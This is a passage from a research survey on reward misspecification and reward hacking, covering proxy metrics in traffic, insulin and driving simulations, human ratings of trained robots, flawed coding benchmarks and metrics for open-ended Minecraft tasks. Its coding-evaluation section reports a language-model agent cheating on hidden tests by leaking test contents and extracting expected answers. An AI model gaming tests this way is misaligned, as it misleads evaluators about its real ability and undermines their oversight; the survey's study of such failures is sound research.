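In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider Skalse and colleagues' standard too strict for practice. They think designers choose a metric because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they usually see. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable metric because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. But automated cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

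Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a good metric relative to a trusted *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. F must have a positive correlation, r, with U across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for F does worse on U than the base policy. Under this definition, a squat jump counts as hacking only if people prefer the base policy's behaviour.

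They proved a lower bound on the improvement in U:

$$\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta F}{\sigma_F} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

ΔF and ΔU are the new policy's gains over the base policy, and σ is each measure's standard deviation under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's. If r is 0.8, a policy that gains 0.9 standard deviations on F with χ² = 1 must gain at least 0.375 on U. For a policy that gains 1.1 on F with χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.125, so the policy might be worse on U than the base policy despite its higher score on F. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train agents on F minus a penalty for distance from the base policy, with a smaller penalty when the correlation is stronger.

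The table gives the median value of U in three of their five test environments. In each case F omitted or replaced something important, such as a patient's health in the insulin task, where F prioritised reducing the cost of insulin.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic restrictions | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on F alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
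| F, with a penalty on different actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| F, with a penalty on different visits (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on U itself | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The third row uses KL divergence, the usual measure of distance in training language models, to compare the actions that two policies choose in each situation. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost the same as the base policy by this measure, even though the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range over many steps. A penalty on the states that the policy visits can detect this drift. Kwa and colleagues found another weakness in KL penalties. If scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, a new policy can copy it nearly all the time and choose actions with extremely high scores just often enough to reach any average score, with almost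 no KL divergence.

The penalised results somewhat overstate what a designer could achieve, because each uses the penalty strength that worked best, which a designer who can't measure U would not know. The penalty on visits worked well across a fairly wide range of strengths, but it also limits how much a policy can improve. In the pandemic task it recovered only about a tenth of the gain that training on U achieved. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar drawback to stopping optimisation early. Its stopping rule prevented a decline in every test but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach of Laidlaw and colleagues by training against a set of metrics that correlate well enough with U, instead of just one.

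All of this depends on a base policy that people already consider acceptable and that at least occasionally does what the improved policy should do. The bound does not apply to a policy that visits states the base policy never reaches. Ordinary driving meets these requirements for traffic control. Eureka's agents start from an untrained policy, so a humanoid learning to run has no acceptable gait to stay close to. A designer could record one from a person or an existing controller, but no such recording exists for a skill that nobody has yet demonstrated. Setting the penalty also requires an estimate of r, so someone has to rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

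## Evidence that high scores can go with unwanted behaviour

The results so far show when an imperfect metric can mislead a search, but to find out whether this happens in practice, someone has to watch high-scoring policies and judge what they do. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small study in which people rated robots trained by Eureka and similar methods. On some tasks, their ratings agreed well with the benchmark scores. When high scores go with unwanted behaviour, in this study and in others, the cause is usually that nobody specified how the task should be done, that the metric tracks the goal only while behaviour stays ordinary, or that the measurement is faulty.

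### Human ratings of trained robots

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips, each showing one rollout of a learned policy. They scored *completion* (whether the robot achieved the task) and, for most clips, *naturalness* (whether it did so in the way the rater expected) on five-point scales. They watched the clips in random order and could not see which method had produced each one. Each clip's benchmark score came from the same episode that the raters watched.

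| Benchmark | Clips | Mean benchmark score (0 to 1) | Mean completion rating (0 to 1) | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (robot arm that assists a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

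Scores and ratings agreed best on Meta-World, where a robot arm does tasks such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. The metric records whether the arm succeeded, which a person can also easily see on video. Even naturalness, which the metric does not measure, had a correlation of 0.71 with the score. On tasks like these, a search guided by the metric will probably find behaviour that people accept.

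The weak correlation on Assistax is poor evidence against its metric. Raters scored the behaviour more generously than the benchmark did because the arm often reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the camera was too far away to show whether the tool touched the skin. At least part of the disagreement therefore comes from errors in the ratings. The interval is also so wide that the true correlation could be nearly as high as Meta-World's.

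On HumanoidBench, the raters' judgements were much less favourable than the benchmark scores. The raters could see the robot well enough, but they did not consider its movements to be walking or crawling.

### When nobody specifies the manner

Eureka's metric for its humanoid measured only forward speed, but strange gaits can also score well when the reward includes a term for posture. HumanoidBench's reward for walking multiplies scores for standing upright, approaching a forward speed of 1 metre per second, and using little effort. Of the 67 walking and crawling policies in the study, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In the paper's examples, the robots flail frantically.

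These gaits could have been a quirk of reinforcement learning, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place. Both earned about as much reward as the high-scoring learned policies, so the fault is in the reward. People who want a robot to walk also expect it to face the way it is going and put one foot in front of the other, but the reward's terms for posture, speed and effort cover neither. A designer could add terms for both, but only after anticipating the problem or seeing it happen.

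In one Assistax task, a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reward includes terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this. Assistax also has a separate reward for human preferences, which the search did not use. That reward was a more suitable measure in this case, since the same policy scored poorly on it.

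The raters gave 75 clips a high completion rating, and 11 of those (15%) had very low naturalness. The researchers chose the clips to cover a range of scores, so this percentage does not estimate how often a search ends in unwanted behaviour.

The study also had only two raters, both authors who knew its purpose, and only about 25 clips had ratings from both. The raters agreed less about naturalness than about completion. The study used only two HumanoidBench tasks, so those results may not hold for other humanoid tasks. Its best evidence depends least on the raters, because the 3-kilonewton force is a measurement and hardly anyone would accept backward hopping as walking.

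### When the metric holds only for ordinary behaviour

A metric can also work well at first and fail once an agent becomes good enough to find unusual behaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of this in four simulations: traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine imperfect metrics, trained agents on each, and evaluated the agents on a separate formula that they treated as the true goal. They repeated this with neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

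Larger networks generally scored higher on the metric, but with five of the nine metrics they did worse on the true goal. In four of these five cases, the decline was abrupt at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*.

One of the abrupt shifts produced an earlier example of the blocked on-ramp in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation. Average speed was again used as a proxy for a short commute. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but made the average commute much longer.

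A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging smoothly and a rising score, with little sign of how larger networks would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design does not address this case, because the roads and traffic stayed the same and only the agent's ability changed.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the metrics were simply bad ones by measuring the correlation between metric and true goal across 30 rollouts of a policy. The correlation was positive in most cases where the agents hacked the metric. It was usually lower for trained policies than for policies from early in training, but still high. The exception was the merging task, where average speed and the true goal were negatively correlated. A designer therefore can't rely on a positive correlation in sample behaviour to show that a metric is safe to maximise.

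Four of the nine metrics caused no decline in the true reward as networks grew. In Riverraid, one metric rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, and their scores rose because the game also gives points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. Another Riverraid metric gave too little weight to smooth movement. It caused no decline with larger networks, but longer training eventually reduced the true reward.

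The kind of error seemed to matter. Four metrics measured the right things with the wrong weights, and larger networks did worse on the true goal with only one of them. The same happened with three of the four metrics that replaced or omitted something in the true goal, and with the ninth, which measured speed only near the merge. These numbers are too small to establish a rule, and they are weak evidence of how often real metrics fail, because Pan and colleagues designed all nine to be imperfect.

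The count also depends on which goal is treated as the true one. In the insulin simulation, the metric was the patient's risk of dangerously low or high blood sugar, and the true goal was the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which raised the overall cost, so the result counts as a failure, though a patient who could easily afford the insulin would probably disagree. Laidlaw and colleagues made roughly the opposite choice in their version of the task.

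Pan and colleagues tried to catch sudden shifts by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and flagging large differences. The method worked fairly well on some tasks. But each detector had at least one task on which it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

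Some errors in reward functions are visible before training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. They developed eight "sanity checks" for reward functions and applied them to those in the papers.

One check compares the total rewards of two trips that people would rank in the same order. In the first, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays safely parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate both totals for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of them the crash scored higher. This is probably because the car earned reward for its progress and the collision penalty was too small to cancel it. Progress along the route indicates good driving only if the trip ends safely.

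Another check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let G be the total reward for a trip. There is some probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p \, G(\text{arrive}) + (1 - p) \, G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose that a parked car scores 0, a safe arrival scores 10 and a crash halfway scores −90. Driving and staying parked then have the same average score if the car arrives safely on 90% of trips, or nine safe trips for each crash. If the route is 1 kilometre long, driving scores higher on average than staying parked for any car that travels more than 9.5 kilometres per collision.

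Knox and colleagues compared these break-even points with rough estimates for human drivers. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the most cautious reward would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. A factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error in the estimate for the teenager. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, so real-world standards should not apply to it.

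Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic collision penalty can teach an untrained driving policy to stay parked. While the car still crashes often, not moving is its best option, so it would never get the practice it needs. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. Either way, the reward that defines the task would have the right value, and any leniency would be a temporary aid to learning.

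At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded particular driving habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one case, researchers noted that their cars did not take the best path around a track during training, partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

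The paper's calculations concern hypothetical trips, so they do not show that any trained car learned to crash. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour that the papers reported. They suggest that the researchers had tuned their rewards by trial and error and would have noticed and fixed such behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring when designers watch how a system behaves, but much less so when an automated search trains hundreds of policies and evaluates them only by their scores.

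A designer could apply the same two checks to a fitness function with almost no effort before starting a search, but they work only for problems the designer can imagine. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of driving research, notes that checking by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour is impractical in a domain this complex. Knox and colleagues propose a more practical test for behaviour that someone has already found suspicious, which is to remove it from the recorded trip, change as little else as possible, and compare the total rewards. If the original trip scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

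### Rewards that work with only one learning setup

All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines how this affects the rewards. It also reports the survey on trial and error that Eureka cites, which had only 24 respondents.

The researchers asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to train an agent in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world, where an animal has to drink before it can eat. The experts chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the four numbers that made up the reward R. They knew the fitness function F, which was again the time the animal spent without hunger. F was exactly what the researchers wanted, so any failure was a gap between R and F.

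Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under it differed significantly from the best policy under F. Booth and colleagues trace some of these errors to the many experts who treated reward as a grade for how good each situation was, whereas a learning algorithm maximises total reward over time.

Rewards that rank states in the correct order can still favour unwanted behaviour. In a made-up example, a designer gives the animal 0 when it is hungry and thirsty, 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 1 when it is fed. An animal that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages about 0.8 per step. An animal that eats can do so for about ten steps before it gets thirsty. If the water is five steps away, it then needs about eleven steps to walk there, drink and return, so it averages about 0.7 per step. The animal that never eats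 therefore earns more reward, even though its fitness is zero.

Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had *overfitted* their reward to their algorithm or settings. A reward is overfitted if it beats some alternative in the setup where the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of setups. To see how common overfitting could be, they took 5,196 possible rewards for the animal and changed the learning algorithm, its learning rate, or how heavily it discounted future reward. The rewards' ranking in one setup was largely uncorrelated with their ranking in another.

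This matters for Eureka because it trains every candidate for a task with the same algorithm and settings. Its winning reward may well be the best one for that setup, and retraining with new random seeds helps confirm that. But the score does not show that the reward would work with a different algorithm or much longer training. The overfitting experiments used a tiny grid world, so the effect could be weaker in robotics. However, the grid world also left unusually little room for overfitting, because there were only four numbers to tune.

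### Coding tests for language-model agents

Similar problems now affect evaluations of language-model agents, which are language models that can carry out tasks on a computer by running commands and editing files. Evaluators usually score an agent's programming by running hidden tests on the code it submits, and assume that it has solved the problem if the tests pass.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this assumption could greatly change its estimate of the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure measures how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it does not measure how long the agent itself can run.

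GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In some attempts, the model hid code in an intermediate submission that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

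| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Passing a hidden test is good evidence of working code only if the programmer could not find out what was in the test. As with the blocked on-ramp, the score reflects the goal only as long as agents behave in the usual way. Picking models by the uncorrected score would select partly for skill at cheating.

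METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Removing the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and it believes the wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, so the highest figure is probably much too high. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

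In other cases the agent does nothing wrong and the test is at fault. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. Each problem comes with the tests from the project's fix, which the agent does not see. OpenAI assembled the set from a larger one in 2024, and had three experts review each problem to remove unfair tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how well that worked. Its engineers audited 138 problems that one of its earlier models, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

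- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working solution with a different name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things that the description did not ask for. One description covers a single fault, but the tests come from a fix for three.
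- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

These flaws give good work a low score, so a search that used such tests as its fitness function would throw away correct solutions.

The benchmark also gave some high scores for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the description did not explicitly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then tested models from three companies and found that all could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. The models had evidently seen some of the answers in training, so a higher score could reflect better memory rather than better programming.

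The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 problems outside the audit could contain further flaws. An audit that starts from failures is poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass, because a solution that passes a weak test counts as a success and nobody checks it again.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, this is because the tasks came from real software projects and were too strict, too vague or misleading as tests. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark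 after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes).

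## Why some tasks have no usable metric

The coding benchmarks had flawed tests, but many open-ended tasks have no fitness function F at all, and for some it is doubtful that anyone could write one. The obstacle varies by task, as does the chance of getting around it with a partial metric.

### What stands in the way of a metric

People can often recognise success when they see it but can't state a rule for it. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) gives two examples, performing a backflip and winning races with good sportsmanship. A backflip is a fairly definite movement, but it is complicated to describe in joint angles and velocities. A simple rule, such as a full backward rotation that ends on both feet, would also accept very clumsy flips. Sportsmanship is itself inexact, and experienced racers could disagree about whether either driver behaved badly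 when two cars touch. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024), which uses human comparisons to guide a reward search, relates the difficulty of stating such rules to Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can tell.

A task may also have many good outcomes, so there is no single target to compare a result with. The organisers of one competition in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks, asked for a house in the style of the surrounding village. They preferred slight deviations to an exact copy, so a score for resemblance to an existing house would have penalised what they wanted. But variety rules out a metric only when the good outcomes share no property that code can detect. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of Minecraft construction tasks, includes a task to build the frame of a two-storey concrete building with a set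 distance between floors. Many different buildings satisfy this, and code can check all of them.

Sometimes a designer could state a rule, but the simulator doesn't record the information needed to apply it. Safety on a real building site depends on regulations, hazard assessments and excavation, among other things. Lee and colleagues score only the aspects of safety they can observe in Minecraft or calculate from the blocks, such as whether blocks float in mid-air and how much stress the structure is under. A more detailed simulator might fix this problem, but it would do little to help measure sportsmanship.

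In other cases F exists but takes too much work to evaluate repeatedly. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues mention tasks whose true measure is the judgement of human experts. A search may train dozens of agents before it returns a result, and the experts would have to assess each one.

Finally, designers may not know what they want until they see some behaviour. Someone who asks for a fast humanoid and gets a squat jump may realise only then that they care about gait. One discovery like this is easy enough to fix by adding gait to F and running the search again. It is harder if every new behaviour changes their mind, because scores are comparable only if F stays the same. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) say that one advantage of human feedback is that it can change as people come to understand the task better.

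### MineDojo's tasks with and without success checks

Eureka raises the problem of open-ended tasks and cites *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of more than 3,000 Minecraft tasks. About half of these, 1,581, are *programmatic*. Each has a goal in English, starting conditions and a success check, which is a function that returns 1 or 0 based on the current state of the game. The goals are all generated from templates and cover surviving for a number of days, harvesting materials, crafting tools and fighting monsters.

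The other 1,560 tasks are *creative*, meaning they have a goal and starting conditions but no success check. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of them, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials, and generated 302 with the language model GPT-3. One task is to build "an epic modern house with two floors and a swimming pool". Code might count the floors and detect the water, but it could not determine whether the house is epic.

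Some creative tasks, such as racing on a pig and growing a cactus up to the sky, are easier to measure, since the game presumably tracks who is riding a pig and how tall a cactus is. Fan and colleagues define creative tasks as those without a straightforward or easily automated criterion, so a criterion may still be possible for some of them. The figure of 1,560 therefore overstates how many could never have a metric.

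To score creative tasks, Fan and colleagues trained a model, MineCLIP, on 640,000 short clips from narrated Minecraft videos, each paired with the narrator's words at that moment. MineCLIP takes a goal in words and the last 16 frames of an agent's view, and returns a score for how well they match. The score can serve as a reward during training, and with a threshold it can also be used to classify an attempt as a success or failure.

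MineDojo tested MineCLIP's success verdicts on four creative tasks: finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet. For each task, people selected 100 successful and 100 failed attempts. MineCLIP's F1 score, which combines how often its success verdicts were right with how many of the real successes it found, was between 97 and 100 out of 100. That is excellent agreement, but a coded check could probably handle all four tasks too, so the test doesn't show whether MineCLIP could recognise an epic house.

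MineCLIP also provided both the only reward and the measure of success for agents on these tasks. By this measure, agents trained on its main version laid a carpet in 98% of attempts and found an ocean in 33%. If MineCLIP had scored some other behaviour as laying a carpet, the agents could have learned that behaviour and still received a high success rate. Eight programmatic tasks had a success check that did not depend on MineCLIP, and results on them were mixed. Agents rewarded with both MineCLIP and this check hunted a cow in 84% of attempts, against 48% with a hand-written reward, but they sheared a sheep in only 12%, against 52%.

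### The BASALT competitions

BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) was a competition held in 2021 and 2022. It used four Minecraft tasks for which its organisers expected reward functions to be hard to write. Competitors received an English description of each task, a simulator with no reward function, and recordings of people doing the tasks.

| Task | Main requirements (2022) | Time limit | What code could probably check | What code would probably miss |
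|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a cave without digging down to it, and stop inside | 3 minutes | Whether the agent dug its way in | Whether a hollow counts as a cave |
| Waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes | Whether there is flowing water | Beauty, and the quality of the view |
| Animal pen | Pen in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, without harming the village | 5 minutes | The number and kind of animals | Some kinds of harm to the village |
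| House | Build a house in the village's style in an appropriate place | 12 minutes | Whether there are walls and a roof | Style, and whether the place is appropriate |

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it chose to end the episode counted as its picture.

BASALT competitors could use almost any method, but the rules barred them from extracting extra information from the simulator, such as whether the agent was in a village. Shah and colleagues wanted methods that would carry over to the real world, where such information is usually unavailable. BASALT therefore doesn't prove that its tasks can't have metrics, because someone with full access to the game could probably write code to check much of the animal-pen task.

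Human judges ranked the entries. A judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same Minecraft world and chose the better one or called a draw. The TrueSkill rating system then turned these choices into scores, much as chess ratings come from wins and losses. The organisers rescaled the scores within each task and averaged them across tasks.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the top three teams in the first year finished close together, each doing well on a different task. Hardly anyone made progress on the house-building task. Even on the cave-finding task, which was meant to be the easiest, the best agents succeeded far less often than people do. Competitors also struggled to tell whether a change had improved their agent, because they had no metric and the public leaderboard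 had too few comparisons to be reliable.

The second year's ranking included two expert players. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give these scores, where higher is better:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First human expert | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
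| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (research prize) | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

Both people beat every agent on every task. The scores are relative to the group, so they don't measure how good GoUp's houses were in absolute terms and can't be compared with the previous year's.

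GoUp relied heavily on hand-written scripts. The team trained image classifiers to find targets such as caves, animals and flat ground, and its agent built the house with fixed sequences of actions that placed pillars, walls and doors. This worked well because the judges saw only the results. But the organisers had set up the competition to encourage learning from human feedback. KAIROS did this by training a reward model on human comparisons, yet it scored slightly below the baseline. It received one of the separate research prizes. Milani and colleagues describe this as a tension between a competition's intent and its evaluation metric. The judges' ranking was itself a metric, and it diverged from what the organisers wanted even though it came from people.

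### Where such tasks stand in 2026

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that turns BASALT into a permanent benchmark, reports that no agent had matched human performance after the two competitions. The best recent evidence of progress comes from Mirror, a system presented in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A video model trained on recordings of people doing the tasks generates a short video of what should happen next, and a second model predicts which keys and mouse movements would make it happen. The agent tries them, and the second model learns from what actually happened. Neither model needs a reward or a record of the keys people pressed.

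After five hours of play, Mirror outperformed every earlier method in the comparison that did not rely on hand-written rules, and it had the highest success rate on the cave and waterfall tasks. Ryu and colleagues believe it is the first system to succeed at the waterfall task through learned behaviour alone. Their results are success rates, while BASALT's were rankings by human judges. A success rate measures how often an agent makes a waterfall, but not whether the waterfall is as beautiful as one a person would make.

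Other recent work replaces the vague part of the task with something measurable. MineCEraft has 723 building instructions and scores the results entirely with coded rules. Some of the instructions are "creative requests", which in practice ask for properties such as asymmetry or more than one ceiling height. The asymmetry rule tests whether a structure exactly matches its mirror image, so an ordinary symmetrical house with one stray block would presumably pass. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their rules detect clear violations but cannot certify quality. Even so, GPT-5 mini, the best model they tested, met all the pass-or-fail requirements on only 40% of the problems. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering solved about 90% of a 25-problem subset. Stronger models have come out since, and as scores rise, it will matter more that a structure can satisfy every rule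 and still be badly designed.

*BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark for creating 3D scenes, leaves more of the task vague and has a model judge the results. An automated renderer produces eight views of each finished scene, and the model scores them against written criteria.

### Is a metric as hard to write as a reward?

In REvolve, Hazra and colleagues describe a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" for searches like Eureka's: anyone who could design a good fitness function could arguably design an effective reward function just as easily. If so, Eureka helps only people who could have written the reward themselves. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues make the milder claim that a metric is not necessarily simpler to design than a reward.

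The stronger claim is wrong for many tasks, because a fitness function only has to detect success, while a reward also has to guide an untrained agent towards it. In MineDojo, all 1,581 programmatic tasks have a success check, but Fan and colleagues wrote shaped rewards for only a small subset because careful ones take so much work to write.

Agents often needed the shaped rewards, too. Fan and colleagues trained agents on eight of these tasks with the success check as the only reward. On six of them, the agents succeeded in 0.3% of attempts or fewer. With hand-written shaped rewards, agents reached between 14% and 63% on five of those six. Results varied widely between training runs, but the shaped rewards did better on all eight tasks, though only trivially on one. Eureka's kettle task is a similar case. Ma and colleagues define the goal of reward design as finding a shaped substitute for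 a true reward that may be hard to optimise directly. That goal makes sense exactly when F is easy to write and hard to learn from.

Booth and colleagues' experiment with the thirsty animal is further evidence against the claim, because more than half of the experts wrote a faulty reward even though they knew the exact fitness function.

The objection is much stronger when the hard part is defining what makes a result good. To write F for a beautiful waterfall, someone would need a formula for beauty. Eureka can't run without that formula, and anyone who had it could put it directly into the reward. Driving well, one of REvolve's test tasks, poses a similar problem.

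Even then, writing the reward might take extra work. The BASALT organisers' first baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually did not make any. The organisers suspected that this was because pouring water is a tiny fraction of what people do in the recordings. An agent that learned only from a beauty score for finished waterfalls might also go a long time without pouring any water. Part of the objection still holds, because Eureka needs F as an input and does not help write it, which is a serious limitation wherever F is the difficult part.

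In many tasks, rules can score some parts but not others. A designer could write rules for the gate and the animals in the pen and leave the rest to a judge. But partial measures like these are risky as goals. BEDD suggests tracking simple quantities during training, such as how often an agent presses the button that places blocks, but warns against optimising them directly because they are easy to exploit.

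### From a missing metric to human feedback

The lack of a task metric F implies only that something else has to rank Eureka's candidates. Using people to rank them also assumes that they can judge the behaviour from what they see, that their judgement matches what the designer wants, that the search budget covers their time, and that no cheaper source would do as well.

BASALT's judges could tell very good behaviour from very bad, ranking both experts at the top and the random agent at the bottom on every task. They had more trouble with agents of similar quality. In 2022 they called a draw in 28% of the cave comparisons and 44% of the animal pen and house comparisons. This is a concern for reward search because candidates in the same round may well produce similar behaviour.

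Judges may also care about different things from the designer. Shah and colleagues noted in their 2021 proposal that human evaluators could give too much weight to unimportant features. This did little harm in a competition, where the goal was to satisfy the judges, but they added that in real applications someone would have to make sure that ratings correlate with real value.

The time needed for human judging is a large obstacle. The 2022 BASALT comparisons took 273 hours of human work for 17 agents on four tasks, or about four hours per agent and task. At that rate, one Eureka run with 80 candidates would need about 320 hours. The actual time would probably be lower, because the BASALT judges also answered several other questions about each pair, and a search only needs to find a good candidate, not rank all of them.

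There are at least three alternatives to having people judge each candidate. One is to learn from demonstrations, as Mirror does. The top three teams in 2021 all learned from recorded demonstrations, and none collected human feedback while their agents trained. The third-placed team, NotYourRL, also trained a reward model on comparisons it generated automatically, for example by always preferring human play to the agent's. This model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task, which is a problem for a humanoid backflip or anything nobody has done yet.

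Another option is to reward novelty, which means rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. This works surprisingly well in many Atari games, where a player who does badly gets stuck or dies, so reaching new situations requires playing well. Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft partly because an open world gives fewer such hints about the goal. For example, a house in the wrong style can be just as novel as one in the right style.

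The last alternative is a model judge such as MineCLIP. The Gran Turismo system uses a model judge to choose between trained agents. In 2021, Shah and colleagues called human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" because any other metric would, they argued, probably require a formal specification of the task. A learned judge weakens that argument because it can learn a standard from examples without anyone writing it down.

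People still provide most of the examples and most of the evidence that the judge works. Fan and colleagues needed human labels to test MineCLIP, and BEDD recommends automated evaluation for quick feedback during development but requires human judges for the final results. People therefore have to supply the standard, but they may not have to score every candidate in the search.

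## Written human feedback as the guide to reward design

The simplest way for a person to supply the standard is to watch a rollout and write down what should change. A language model then edits the reward code, a new policy is trained on the edited reward, and the person reviews the new rollout. This loop does not need a fitness function F.

### Five rewards for one humanoid

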